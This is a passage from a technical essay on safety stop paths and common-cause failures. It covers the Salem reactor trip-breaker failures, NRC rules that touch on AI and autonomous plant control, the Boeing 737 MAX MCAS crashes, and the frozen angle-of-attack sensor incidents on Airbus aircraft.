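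The manual trip succeeded because the operators' switch also energized the shunt coils, whose simpler mechanism did not depend on the jammed latch. Houston attributes more than 70% of known trip-breaker failures to the undervoltage mechanism, and suggests that constant heating from its current may be one reason. The fail-safe design keeps the undervoltage coil live whenever the reactor runs, so that a loss of power triggers a trip, but it did not protect against the friction that jammed the latches. The shunt coils were not fail-safe, and the plant's safety analysis had not relied on them.

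### How much the second breaker was worth

NRC analysts later put numbers on the trip system. In their model, each train fails on demand with probability 0.0015, mostly because of its breaker. If the two failed independently, both would fail with probability

0.0015² = 0.00000225,

or about once in 440,000 demands. The analysts assumed instead that when one train fails, the other fails too with probability 0.19. Both then fail with probability

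0.0015 × 0.19 = 0.000285,

or about once in 3,500 demands. Allowing for shared causes makes the pair more than a hundred times less reliable, and the second breaker reduces the risk only about fivefold.

For the February events, the analysts set the probability that both trains fail to 1, because both had. They then estimated the conditional core damage probability, the chance that an event with these failures would go on to damage the core. That would require the operators to miss the manual trip as well, with an assumed probability of 0.1, followed by at least one of three further failures:

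- The relief valves and other equipment fail to limit the pressure in the reactor (0.0088).
- The auxiliary feedwater system fails to cool it (0.0043).
- The operators fail to inject boron, which absorbs neutrons and can replace the rods (0.01).

Because these numbers are small, adding them is accurate enough:

0.1 × (0.0088 + 0.0043 + 0.01) ≈ 0.0023

This is about one chance in 430 for each event, and 0.0046 for the two together. The figure probably overstates the danger on those two days, because the analysts did not adjust the model for low power. It also depends heavily on the 0.1, a default value. Assuming operators were ten times as dependable would have reduced the result for each event to 0.00023.

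NRC's *LER No. 311/83-001 and 311/82-072* applies the same model to the January event at Salem 2, when one breaker stuck but the automatic trip still worked. The chance that the other breaker would stick too was 0.19, and the core damage probability for the complete failure that followed was 0.0023. Multiplying the two gives a core damage probability of about 0.00044 for the January event, roughly a fifth of that for the later failure.

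In March 1983, Houston faced a practical version of this problem. The company wanted to restart Salem 1 and test each undervoltage trip about once a month instead of every two months. The NRC's goal was that the trip system should be unavailable no more than 0.00003 of the time. Houston calculated the necessary test interval in two ways, where U is the average unavailability, λ the number of failures a year and t the interval in years:

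- If the breakers always fail together, U = λt/2. One failure of the whole system in 250 reactor-years gives λ = 0.004, and the breakers need a test about every 6 days.
- If the breakers fail independently, U = (λt)²/3. Twenty-one single-breaker failures in 220 reactor-years give λ = 0.095, and a test every 35 days is enough.

Houston took the two results as rough support for the company's proposal, while warning that both models might be grossly oversimplified. But a 30-day interval meets the goal only under the second model, which leaves out common causes and gives an unavailability of about 0.00002. The first model gives 0.00016, more than five times the goal. Events that call for a trip occurred about ten times a year at a typical reactor, so the automatic trip would fail once every 5,000 years under the second model and once every 600 years under the first. The breakers had just failed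 together at Salem, so the second model is harder to defend.

The company also proposed to test the shunt trips weekly, but Houston thought this might do more harm than good. During a test, a bypass breaker replaces the one being tested, and both working breakers then take their signals from a single logic train, so one fault in that train could block an automatic trip. Each test also wears the mechanism. Yet the NRC attributed the January failure to dirt that had built up because the breaker operated so rarely.

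### Changes at Salem and elsewhere

The most direct remedy was to let the automatic signal energize the shunt coils too. The NRC's *Generic Implications of ATWS Events at the Salem Nuclear Plant* records that the agency required this change at all reactors made by Westinghouse or Babcock & Wilcox. A loss of power opens the breakers through the undervoltage coils, and a stuck undervoltage latch no longer blocks the automatic trip. Both coils still act on the same breaker, so a jam in the breaker itself could defeat both.

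Plants also had to test each kind of trip separately while running. A test that uses both coils at once can hide a failed coil, just as the manual trip of 22 February hid the stuck latches. Operators could no longer restart after an unplanned shutdown until someone had analysed the shutdown.

The manufacturer tested each of Salem's new undervoltage attachments 25 times, and the company tested each one ten more times after installation. The attachment had to push at least twice as hard as the breaker required. New instructions told the operators to trip the reactor by hand as soon as the panel showed a demand for a trip, without first assessing the plant. NRC staff sampled five of the operators' test papers and found that only one listed all seven steps of the manual trip correctly, and the agency insisted that operators practice in a control room or simulator.

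Other plants had similar trouble. NRC's *Failures of the Undervoltage, Trip Function of Reactor Trip System Breakers* (1983) reports that three of eight breakers at Maine Yankee were slow to open, the worst taking 10.3 seconds. A breaker of that type should open in under a tenth of a second. A breaker at Arkansas Nuclear One passed its official test and failed a few days later. The reports covered breakers from both General Electric and Westinghouse, so buying one of each would not have guaranteed independence. The exact type used at Salem did better elsewhere. NRC's *Closeout of IE Bulletin 83-01* covers 50 facilities and reports undervoltage malfunctions at only two sites besides Salem.

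The failures also helped to settle a long argument over anticipated transients without scram, in which a reactor fails to trip after an ordinary disturbance such as a loss of feedwater. NRC staff had studied the problem for more than a decade. *Amendments to 10 CFR 50 Related to Anticipated Transients Without Scram* (Minogue, 1983) gives the arguments against a rule: existing protection systems already met the approved standards and had redundancy, and the NRC could deal with unreliable plants one at a time. In favour of a rule, it cites the new example of Salem, where a shared fault had defeated the redundancy. The staff estimated that the rule would cost the industry about $525 million. Most public comments came from utilities, and the most frequent comment was that no rule was needed.

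The NRC adopted the rule, 10 CFR 50.62, in 1984. Every pressurized-water reactor must have equipment, different from the trip system, that automatically shuts off the turbine and starts the auxiliary feedwater if a trip fails. Reactors made by Combustion Engineering and Babcock & Wilcox also need a second, different system to cut power to the rods. After Salem, the NRC staff had proposed extending this second requirement to Westinghouse reactors, but the rule does not do so. Westinghouse reactors, like those at Salem, therefore rely on the added shunt trip and on equipment that limits the damage if the rods stay up. The 90-second analysis supports this choice, since shutting off the turbine in time keeps the pressure within limits. Other means, such as boron, must still stop the chain reaction.

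### When the shared part is software

A digital protection system can run the same program in every channel, as the two units on Ariane 5 did. In 1993 the NRC adopted a policy requiring applicants to analyse each postulated common-mode failure and, if one could disable a safety function, to provide a different means of performing that function. Applied to the breakers of 1983, that approach would have led to the shunt coil as the different means of opening them.

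The policy has since become more flexible. Veil's *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures in Digital Instrumentation and Control* explains that the staff asked in 2022 to widen the use of risk information, and the Commission agreed. A designer may now argue that measures other than diversity are enough because a common-cause failure is sufficiently unlikely or its effects sufficiently mild. NRC's *BTP 7-19* (2024) gives the staff's criteria for judging such arguments.

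NRC's *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025) proposes to require designers to address any common-cause failure that could degrade or defeat a safety function. The 1991 edition of the standard, which the regulations currently use, has no such clause. The proposal treats the rest of the new clause, on how to meet the requirement, as guidance. The requirement would cover more than the trip system, in line with J. Ebersole's suggestion soon after Salem, recorded in NRC's *Electrical Systems Minutes* (1983), that the staff look for common-mode failures in all reactor safety systems.

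There is a good case for flexibility, because a second system adds cost, maintenance and its own spurious trips. But a risk argument has to quantify the shared failures, which is hard. Even for the breakers, Houston's two models differed by a factor of six in the test interval, although both were based on the same plants.

### AI and reactors that run themselves

Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, recalls that three years earlier nobody mentioned AI and nuclear power in the same sentence, whereas now even regulators embrace the technology. The NRC's web page on the subject, *Super Intelligence* (2026), uses that term instead of "artificial intelligence", following an executive order of September 2026. It lists plant monitoring among the uses the agency expects. An international group of nuclear experts has also worked through a trial case on real-time monitoring, according to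 Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026).

Software could have helped at Salem by improving monitoring. The evidence of the first failure was in the computer's record for three days, and a program that compared each trip signal with the position of the breakers would have found it at once, without any AI. A more sophisticated program would have done little to improve the trip logic, because the logic produced the correct signal both times and the latches did not respond.

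Automatic control is also expanding. In March 2026 the NRC (2026) issued Part 53, a new way to license reactors. K&L Gates' *What Part 53 Previews for Future Rulemakings* (2026) explains that Part 53 permits load following, in which a plant changes its output automatically in response to outside signals. The older rules do not allow this. The operator must show that electricity demand cannot push the reactor into unsafe operation, so something other than the controller must be able to override it.

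For conventional US reactors, the NRC's General Design Criteria are fairly clear that the protection system must be separate enough from the control systems to still meet all its requirements if one of them fails. Under this rule, if a learning controller made bad decisions, the trip would still have its own sensors, logic and breakers to stop the reactor.

Simplicity makes it much easier to demonstrate that a system meets the General Design Criteria, although the criteria do not require it. Engineers can exhaustively test a comparison between a water level and a fixed limit, but not a large neural network. In Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025), an NRC official says that the existing regulations are flexible enough to adapt to AI, but that verifying its explainability is subtler. In slides presented in September 2025, the NRC lists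 software for critical applications among eight areas where its rules and guidance may have gaps.

Even the separation requirement may become easier to depart from. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes a July 2026 proposal that would let applicants justify departures from the General Design Criteria in the licence application instead of requesting a separate exemption. The proposal covers reactor licensing as a whole and does not single out protection systems. NRC chairman Ho Nieh expected the Commission to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

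Another of the eight gaps concerns rules that assume a person will act. If a plant ran fully autonomously, according to Nuclear Engineering International, guidance on keeping control rooms fit for people might shift towards protecting equipment. At Salem, the operators were the last working part of the stop path. In the NRC's model, they had a 90% chance of tripping the reactor by hand. Without them or a replacement, the core damage probability for each event would have been 0.023 instead of 0.0023, even if the boron injection had worked equally well. New reactor designs may tolerate a missed trip better than Salem could, but a designer who removes the operators still has to replace the manual trip with something that does not share the automatic trip's faults.

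## Boeing's MCAS and the cutout switches

Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX had two switches that cut power to the motor a faulty controller was driving. Unlike the breakers at Salem, which did not open on the automatic stop command, these switches worked. Two of the aircraft still crashed, killing everyone on board: Lion Air flight 610 off Jakarta on 29 October 2018, with 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, with 157. The controller was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software with a single task.

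### What MCAS did

The horizontal stabilizer is the small wing at the tail. On a 737 the whole surface pivots to trim the aircraft, which means keeping its pitch steady without the pilot pushing or pulling on the control column. One electric motor moves the stabilizer, on commands from the flight computers or from thumb switches on the pilots' control wheels. Pilots can also move it by hand, by turning a large wheel beside each seat. A cockpit scale shows its position in units of one degree, from 0, fully nose-down, to about 17. Neutral is 4, and both accident flights took off with settings of around 6.

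MCAS dealt with a handling problem in steep nose-up manoeuvres flown by hand with the wing flaps retracted. It used the flap position, the speed and the angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the wing. When that angle passed a threshold, MCAS moved the stabilizer nose-down, so the pilot had to pull harder to raise the nose further. When the angle fell again, MCAS moved the stabilizer back.

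Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Interim report* (2020) gives 9.3 seconds as the planned length of one activation on flight 302. The bureau's final report, *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), gives the rate as 0.27 degrees a second. One activation therefore moved the stabilizer by

0.27 × 9.3 ≈ 2.5 degrees.

That is about a seventh of its full travel, but more than half of the nose-down travel remaining on flight 302 when MCAS first activated.

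A pilot could stop MCAS at any moment with the thumb switches, but this also reset it, and MCAS activated again if the measured angle of attack was still too high five seconds later. Boeing had assumed that pilots would keep trimming until they had fully reversed the change MCAS had made, so each new activation would start from a correctly trimmed aircraft. If a pilot trimmed only briefly, they reversed a fraction of a degree of the nose-down trim, and MCAS could then add another 2.5 degrees.

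### One sensor at a time

The 737 MAX has two flight control computers, each of which reads an angle-of-attack vane on its own side of the nose. Only one computer ran MCAS on each flight. The left one ran it on the first flight after power-up, and the two then alternated. MCAS did not use the other vane, even though that vane's reading was available on the aircraft.

Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as a "major" failure, two classes below "catastrophic", and a single sensor was acceptable for that class. The rating depended on pilots responding quickly.

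Each vane turns two independent electrical pick-offs, so the sensor had some internal redundancy. On flight 302 both gave the same wrong angle, because the fault was in the vane that turned them. *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines*, from France's accident investigation bureau (BEA), reports the sensor manufacturer's conclusion that an object, most likely a bird, had struck the vane and broken it off. The left reading jumped to 74.5 degrees while the right one stayed near 15. No airliner flies at 74.5 degrees, so a simple check for implausible values would have caught the error. Lion Air's sensor had a constant error of 21 degrees, which is harder to detect without comparing the left and right readings.

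The aircraft was supposed to warn pilots when the vanes disagreed. In 2017, Boeing discovered that the display software showed this warning only if the airline had bought an optional angle-of-attack indicator, as about 20% of airlines had. Boeing judged that the error did not affect safety and scheduled the correction for 2020. Lion Air had not bought the indicator, so its pilots did not get the warning.

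Boeing also had to disable an existing stop path to make MCAS work. On every 737, pulling the control column back interrupts nose-down electric trim. MCAS was meant to trim nose-down while the pilot was pulling, so Boeing modified the first officer's column switch to suspend the interruption while MCAS was active. Pilots naturally pull back when the nose falls, but doing so no longer stopped the trim motor.

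The 737 MAX has two cutout switches side by side behind the thrust levers. Moving either one removes power from the trim motor, which disables both the automatic trim and the pilots' electric trim. On the previous generation of 737, one switch cut the automatic trim and the other cut the pilots' electric trim, so a crew could stop the computer and still trim with their thumb switches.

### The flight that landed

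On 28 October 2018, engineers in Bali replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX that had been showing speed and altitude faults. The replacement sensor had a 21-degree error, and the installation test did not reveal it.

That evening the aircraft flew to Jakarta as flight 043. The captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, ran for the whole flight, and MCAS repeatedly trimmed the nose down. The crew moved the cutout switches and the trimming stopped. *Pilot who hitched a ride saved doomed Lion Air's 737* (The Jakarta Post, 2019) cites unnamed people familiar with the matter as saying that a third pilot, travelling in the cockpit, told the crew to cut the motor's power. The first officer then trimmed by hand until the end of the flight, according to a passage of the Indonesian interim report quoted in the pilots' forum thread *Indonesian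 aircraft missing off Jakarta*.

According to the same passage, the automatic trimming resumed as soon as the first officer stopped trimming against it. The crew had therefore been correcting the stabilizer electrically before they cut the power, and it was probably not far out of position by then.

FlightGlobal's *Ill-fated 737 Max crew left unaware of prior flight* reports that after landing, the captain logged three faults but did not mention the stick shaker, the runaway trim or the crew's use of the cutout switches. The crew had also returned the switches to their normal position, which deprived the maintenance engineers of another clue. The engineers cleaned and tested other components and released the aircraft for the next morning's flight.

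### Lion Air 610

On flight 610, MCAS first activated as soon as the flaps were fully retracted, about two minutes after take-off. In ten seconds it moved the stabilizer from 6.1 to 3.8 units. The captain called for the flaps to be extended again, which switched MCAS off for more than two and a half minutes, because it worked only with the flaps retracted. The crew could not have known why, since neither the flight manual nor their training mentioned MCAS. The flaps were then retracted again, with no discussion on the voice recorder, and MCAS restarted in the same second that they finished retracting.

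Over the next five minutes or so, MCAS activated 21 times. The captain trimmed against it each time and kept the stabilizer between about 4.5 and 6.3 units, which was enough to keep the aircraft flying. Meanwhile, the first officer searched the handbook for the unreliable airspeed checklist and answered calls from air traffic control. Neither pilot identified the problem as runaway trim, whose memorized procedure includes the cutout switches. The motor stopped whenever the captain trimmed, so the trim may have seemed to be working.

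The captain then handed control to the first officer. In the last minute, MCAS trimmed nose-down for about 24 seconds in total and the first officer trimmed nose-up for 10. The stabilizer moved from 5.4 units to 0.3, close to the nose-down limit. The first officer was pulling on the column with 93 pounds (42 kilograms) of force as the aircraft dived into the sea.

According to Molloy (2019) in *Lion Air Flight 610*, the Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors. Cutting power to the stabilizer motor while the captain still had the stabilizer near its proper position would very likely have ended the emergency, as it had the night before.

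### Ethiopian 302

The crew of flight 302 did use the cutout switches. MCAS activated at 05:40:00 UTC, once the flaps had retracted, and moved the stabilizer from 4.6 units to 2.1. The captain trimmed nose-up for two seconds, which brought it to about 2.3. Five seconds later MCAS activated again and moved it to 0.4. The captain trimmed nose-up for nine seconds and brought it back to 2.3. The first officer suggested the cutout, the captain agreed, and at about 05:40:38 the crew moved the switches to the cutout position.

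Five seconds later the flight recorder registered a third MCAS command, but the stabilizer did not move. The crew had deactivated the controller, but the stabilizer was still about 2.5 units out of position, and they had to pull with an average force of 94 pounds to stop the nose from dropping. Cutting the power was enough at Salem because gravity then moved the control rods, but a stabilizer stays where the last command left it until somebody moves it. The cutout switches had just disconnected the motor that could do so.

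The crew could now trim only with the hand wheel. One unit of trim takes 15 turns, so correcting 2.5 units would have taken about 38. At 05:41:51 the first officer tried the wheel for about five seconds and reported that it was not working. Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau later used a test rig in Seattle to measure the force needed to turn the wheel. The rig could not reproduce an error of more than 1.5 units, so the last row of the table gives Boeing's calculation for the accident.

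| Speed | Stabilizer out of position by | Force on the wheel | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the ground | 0 | 9 pounds | Easy |
| 250 knots | 0 | 15 pounds | Possible with one hand |
| 340 knots | 0 | 21 pounds | Jerky, and tiring over 15 turns |
| 340 knots | 1.5 units | 30 to 40 pounds | Impossible with one hand |
| 340 knots, flight 302 | 2.5 units | 42 to 53 pounds | First officer could not turn it |

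The wheel was this stiff for two reasons. Aviation Week's *ET302 Interim Report Fingers MAX Flight-Control System, Offers No Analysis* explains that pulling on the column, which the pilots had to do to stay level, increases the load on the tail and makes the stabilizer harder to move. Letting go would have reduced the load, but the aircraft would have descended, and it was only about 3,000 feet above the airfield. The second reason was speed. FlightGlobal reports that in simulations with the accident's trim setting, pilots could not turn the wheel above 220 knots. Air loads rise roughly with the square of the speed, so at 340 knots they are about (340 ÷ 220)² ≈ 2.4 times as high as at 220. The engines were still at take-off power, and the aircraft accelerated further, to between 360 and 375 knots.

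After two and a half minutes of this, the captain said "Put them up", and the voice recorder picked up a click that sounded like the cutout switches. Electric trim and MCAS were both available again. The crew tried to engage the autopilot and gave two very short nose-up trim inputs. Five seconds after the second input, at 05:43:21, MCAS activated for the fourth time and moved the stabilizer from 2.3 units to 1.0. The nose dropped and the crew could not raise it. The recordings ended 23 seconds later.

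In principle, restoring power to the trim motor could have saved the aircraft, but the crew would have needed to understand how MCAS worked. The captain's earlier nine-second input had moved the stabilizer by 1.9 units, or 0.21 units a second. At that rate, about 12 seconds of continuous trimming would have removed the whole error, though higher air loads might have slowed the motor. MCAS could not act while a pilot held the thumb switch, and after releasing it the crew would have had five seconds to cut the power again.

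| | Lion Air 043 | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian 302 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty sensor | Left, 21 degrees wrong | Left, 21 degrees wrong | Left, up to 59 degrees wrong |
| Cutout switches | Used | Not used | Used, then restored after about 150 seconds |
| Trimming by hand | Worked | Not tried | Wheel too stiff |
| Outcome | Landed | Crashed | Crashed |

### How fast pilots were supposed to react

In its certification work, Boeing assumed that pilots would begin to counter an unwanted trim movement within three or four seconds. MCAS moves the stabilizer 0.27 units per second, so in four seconds it moves it about 1.1 units, less than half of a full activation.

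The captain first trimmed against MCAS 11 seconds after it started on Lion Air 610, and after 14 seconds on Ethiopian 302. In both cases the first activation had already run its full course. Later responses were faster, at about six seconds for the second activation on flight 302 and three to six seconds for most of those on flight 610. The assumed reaction time was therefore roughly right for pilots who had come to expect the movement, but too short by a factor of about three for pilots meeting it for the first time with a stick shaker running. On flight 302, the crew took 38 seconds from the first activation to decide to use the cutout switches.

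Boeing's other assumption, that pilots would trim until they had removed the whole disturbance, mattered at least as much. On flight 302, the captain trimmed for two seconds after the first activation, but undoing it would have taken about 12 seconds on the thumb switch. BEA points out that crews who re-enacted the flight in Boeing's simulator found it instinctive to use as much trim as they needed. Those crews probably knew beforehand that trim would be the difficulty, so their behaviour is a poor guide to what a surprised pilot would do.

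### The dispute over the crew

Ethiopia's final report gives only one probable cause for the crash, the repeated nose-down commands that MCAS issued because of the faulty sensor reading (reproduced in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*). The French and American investigators agree that MCAS played this part, but they think the report leaves out the crew's role.

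BEA focuses on the 76 seconds between the sensor failure and the first MCAS activation. A stick shaker after take-off calls for a memorized stall-recovery procedure, which includes disconnecting the autopilot and the autothrottle. The captain instead tried to engage the autopilot, and succeeded on the third attempt. The crew didn't mention the messages that the two airspeed displays and the two altitude displays disagreed, and probably never noticed them. The autothrottle stayed engaged and, because of the bad sensor data, never reduced the engines from take-off power. The first officer, who had 361 flying hours, seems to have been overwhelmed from the start.

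BEA says that later in the flight the crew used too little electric trim and did not reduce thrust, which together made the forces on the control column and the manual trim wheel unmanageable. BEA also criticizes the airline for sharing information about MCAS after the Lion Air crash only through an electronic document system, which could not show whether pilots had read and understood it.

The US National Transportation Safety Board had similar objections. It took the unusual step of publishing its comments itself because Ethiopia had not included them in the final report (NTSB, 2022). A month later, it added objections to several of the report's findings (NTSB, 2023). BEA also complains that Ethiopia removed passages showing the first officer's difficulties from the published cockpit transcript.

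The measurements support BEA's point about speed. At 250 knots, with the stabilizer in position, a tester could turn the wheel with one hand, so slowing down and trimming more before the cutout would have made manual recovery far more likely. But the captain's instruments made the excess speed hard to recognize. The left display read about 25 knots too low, red warning stripes covered its whole speed scale, and the stick shaker warned of a stall while the overspeed alarm warned of excessive speed. Reducing thrust during a stall warning also goes against a pilot's training.

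BEA's list and Ethiopia's probable cause are compatible, since the same failed vane set off MCAS and produced the false warnings that the crew handled badly. BEA's case also shows that the cutout switches led to a safe state only if the crew had already trimmed the aircraft and kept its speed down. The fault that made the switches necessary also made both tasks harder.

### The redesign

Regulators grounded the 737 MAX after the second crash, and it began returning to service in late 2020 with new software. Boeing describes three changes to MCAS:

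- It turns on only if both angle-of-attack sensors agree.
- It activates only once in response to a false reading.
- It can never move the stabilizer further than a pilot can override with the control column.

Requiring both sensors to agree is two-out-of-two voting. As with the safety channels described earlier, this makes an unwanted action much rarer but a failure to act more common. That tradeoff suits MCAS because the aircraft can fly without it. If the sensors disagree, the software cannot determine which is right, but it can stay off. A controller that has to keep working needs a third sensor to break the tie, which is why Airbus flight computers have three.

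Two vanes can still be wrong in the same way, for example if both freeze in position. The other two changes limit the effect of such an error. Because MCAS activates only once per event, it can no longer move the stabilizer further out of position each time a pilot trims briefly. The limit on how far it can move the stabilizer lets the crew hold the nose up with the column alone, even if they don't use the cutout switches. If they do use them, the stabilizer should be much closer to its proper position, and they should need the hand wheel less.

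A US law passed in December 2022 goes further and requires a third source of angle-of-attack information, which estimates the angle from other flight data. It also requires a way for pilots to silence a false stall warning. Once the largest version, the 737 MAX 10, is certified, every MAX that leaves the factory must have both features, and airlines have three years to retrofit the rest of the fleet.

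## Airbus flight computers: Lufthansa 1829 and AirAsia 8501

In November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors froze on a Lufthansa Airbus A320-family jet, and the flight computers relied on the readings from those two. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet, and the crew needed nearly an hour to turn off the protection that was pushing its nose down. Less than eight weeks later, someone in the cockpit of an Indonesia AirAsia A320 apparently cut the power to two computers to clear a minor warning. The crew lost control, and all 162 people on board died.

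### Seven computers and three control laws

A320 pilots steer with a sidestick, a small joystick beside each seat. It sends electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces hydraulically. The final report on the AirAsia crash, KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2015), comes from Indonesia's transport safety committee and lists seven flight control computers:

- Two elevator aileron computers (ELACs) normally control pitch, through the elevators and the stabilizer at the tail.
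- Three spoiler elevator computers (SECs) control the spoilers, which are panels on the wings, and can take over the elevators and stabilizer.
- Two flight augmentation computers (FACs) make automatic rudder movements and limit how far the rudder can turn. FAC 2 takes over if FAC 1 fails.

A control law is the set of rules these computers use to convert stick movements into movements of the control surfaces. In normal law, the computers keep the aircraft within fixed limits, or "protections", however hard the pilot pulls. Alternate and direct law are fallback modes with fewer protections.

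| | Normal law | Alternate law | Direct law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near a stall | Computers limit the angle of attack | Stall warning and a gentle nose-down signal | Stall warning only |
| Pitch limit | 30° up, 15° down | None | None |
| Bank limit | 67° | None | None |
| Limit on g-forces | Yes | Yes | None |
| Automatic pitch trim | Yes | Yes | No |

The aircraft automatically switches to a lower control law when it loses too many computers or too much of the data they need. If every computer failed, the pilots could still move the rudder with their pedals and the stabilizer with a hand wheel.

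The A320 has no counterpart to the 737 MAX's cutout switches. No single switch turns off all seven computers, and none selects alternate law. Pilots can turn off an individual computer with its push button or circuit breaker, or they can cut off a source of data. The effect depends on which computers and data sources remain. Switching off FAC 1 changes little, because FAC 2 takes over, but losing both FACs puts the aircraft in alternate law, even if all the ELACs and SECs still work.

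### Lufthansa 1829

Lufthansa Flight 1829, an Airbus A321 with 109 people on board, took off from Bilbao for Munich in the rain at 07:48 on 5 November 2014. About eight minutes into the climb, in air at −35°C, the heated vanes of angle-of-attack sensors 1 and 2 stopped moving, according to an interim report by Germany's air accident investigation bureau (BFU, 2015). The flight recorder shows constant values of 4.2 and 4.6 degrees, while Airbus's analysis gives a frozen value of 4.5 degrees.

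The frozen reading was harmless at first because it was below AlphaProt, the angle of attack at which stall protection starts. AlphaProt falls as the aircraft approaches the speed of sound, because the wing then stalls at a smaller angle. By 08:03:52, the aircraft had accelerated to Mach 0.675 and AlphaProt had fallen to 4.2 degrees, 0.3 degrees below the frozen reading.

The commander had noticed that the band marking the protection on the speed display was rising unusually fast. The co-pilot, who was flying, climbed more gently so that the aircraft could gain speed, then disconnected the autopilot and lowered the nose slightly. These would have been sensible reactions to a real shortage of speed, but here they made the fault worse because extra speed lowered the protection's threshold further. With the autopilot on, the protection would have started one degree above AlphaProt, but with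 it off, the protection started at AlphaProt, so disconnecting the autopilot activated another automatic controller.

The protection pushed the nose down. In 15 seconds the nose sank from 4.5 degrees above the horizon to 3.5 below, even though the co-pilot pulled the stick as far as three-quarters of the way back, and the rate of descent reached 4,000 feet a minute. About 45 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, he said that the aircraft was barely responding, and the commander took over and pulled the stick all the way back. At 08:05:20 the aircraft was flying steadily at about 27,000 feet, having lost about 4,000 feet. The commander had to hold the stick about two-thirds of the way back to keep it there.

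The pull grew with speed because of the way the protection uses the stick. While it is active, the stick no longer asks for a manoeuvre but for an angle of attack, from AlphaProt with the stick released to a higher limit, AlphaMax, with the stick fully back. The computers lower the nose if the measured angle is above the one requested. A frozen measurement never comes down, so the nose keeps dropping until the pilot requests at least 4.5 degrees. At Mach 0.675, AlphaMax was 5.8 degrees. If the request rises evenly with stick position, the pilot had to pull back by

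(4.5 − 4.2) ÷ (5.8 − 4.2) ≈ 0.19,

or about a fifth of the stick's travel. By Mach 0.79 both limits had fallen, and it took two-thirds. At a speed high enough to bring AlphaMax below 4.5 degrees, even a full pull would not have been enough. Airbus warned other airlines of this possibility a month later.

### How two frozen sensors outvoted a working one

Each sensor feeds its own air data reference unit (ADR), which passes the angle of attack to the flight computers. The ELACs calculate the mean of the three angles and reject any ADR whose value is too far from it. BFU does not give the limit, so take invented readings and an invented limit of 1.5 degrees. Sensors 1 and 2 have frozen at 4.2 degrees, and sensor 3 correctly reads 1.0. The mean is

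(4.2 + 4.2 + 1.0) ÷ 3 ≈ 3.1 degrees.

The frozen sensors are 1.1 degrees from the mean and the working one is 2.1 degrees from it, so the ELACs reject the working one. Adjusting the limit would not help, because when two sensors agree, the third is always twice as far from the mean as they are and so is the first to exceed the limit. If only sensor 1 had frozen, the same rule would have correctly rejected it.

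On flight 1829, the ELACs rejected ADR 3 at 08:04:54, a minute after the nose began to drop. The protection had not depended on this rejection, because as long as the ELACs accept ADRs 1 and 2, they calculate with those two alone and use the third only as a check. Sensor 3 could have prevented the dive only by causing the ELACs to reject one of the other two, which was impossible because those two had frozen at nearly the same value.

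Three sensors of the same kind, heated in the same way and flying through the same cloud, are clearly vulnerable to a common-cause failure, but there is little physical evidence of one here. The manufacturer examined all three with the BFU present and found no contamination, damage or defect that would explain why two had stuck.

### Why switching off unit 3 did nothing

The aircraft was now stable but still in normal law, with the protection active. The autopilot would not engage, and the protection blocked any further nose-up trim, so a pilot had to keep pulling back on the sidestick. The crew searched their handbook and found no procedure that fitted. They reset the two FACs, one after the other, without any visible effect.

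The crew then asked the airline's technicians for help by text message. The aircraft had automatically sent the readings of all three sensors to the ground at 08:11, seven minutes after the dive began. But the display on board showed a fault in sensor 3, the one that worked. The technicians suggested checking the sensor values and, if necessary, switching off ADR 3. The crew switched it off at 08:36, but nothing changed because the ELACs had already rejected ADR 3 and were still using the two frozen sensors. The crew then switched it back on.

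At 08:52 the technicians wrote that sensors 1 and 2 might be frozen at too high an angle. They suggested switching off ADRs 1 and 2, and warned that this would put the aircraft in alternate law. Five minutes later they added that switching off ADR 2 alone might be enough. The crew did so at 08:59. The ELACs now had only ADR 1, which was not enough for normal law, so the aircraft changed to alternate law. The protection ended, and the commander could stop pulling.

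The ELACs still excluded the working sensor, and the only angle of attack they accepted was a frozen one. The dangerous function stopped because it no longer had the data it needed to run. This form of deactivation, removing a controller's inputs, came 55 minutes after the dive began.

The earlier FAC resets turned out to be useful because the FACs no longer rejected any ADR afterwards, so they still had two ADRs when the crew switched off the second. Once the protection had ended, the crew could engage the autopilot again. They used the remaining flight time to prepare for the landing, and the aircraft reached Munich safely at 09:49.

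### The emergency procedure

On 8 December 2014, Airbus sent operators of the A320 family a temporary procedure. If the protection wrongly pushed the nose down, pilots were to switch off two of the three ADRs. The next day the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) made the procedure mandatory through emergency directive 2014-0266-E and required airlines to inform their pilots before their next flight. A similar directive covered the larger A330 and A340.

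The crew can switch off any two units without knowing which sensors are wrong, because the stall protection cannot run on the one that remains. If they switch off only one unit, or none, two frozen sensors may still be in use and give matching readings. The drawback of switching off two is that the pilots lose the stall protection altogether, including when they might really need it.

The emergency procedure dealt with the consequences of frozen sensors but did not prevent the freezing. The US Department of Transportation describes a later rule that replaced the US version of the procedure and requires airlines to replace certain angle-of-attack sensors, inspect others and test their heating.

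### The same fault in 2008

Frozen sensors had already contributed to a fatal A320 crash. On 27 November 2008, XL Airways Germany flew the aircraft from Perpignan, France, to check its systems before returning it to its owner, Air New Zealand. France's BEA lists two XL Airways pilots, an Air New Zealand pilot and four engineers on board. Three days earlier, workers had rinsed the aircraft without covering its angle-of-attack sensors, according to the accident archive BAAA. Water got inside, and sensors 1 and 2 froze at 32,000 feet.

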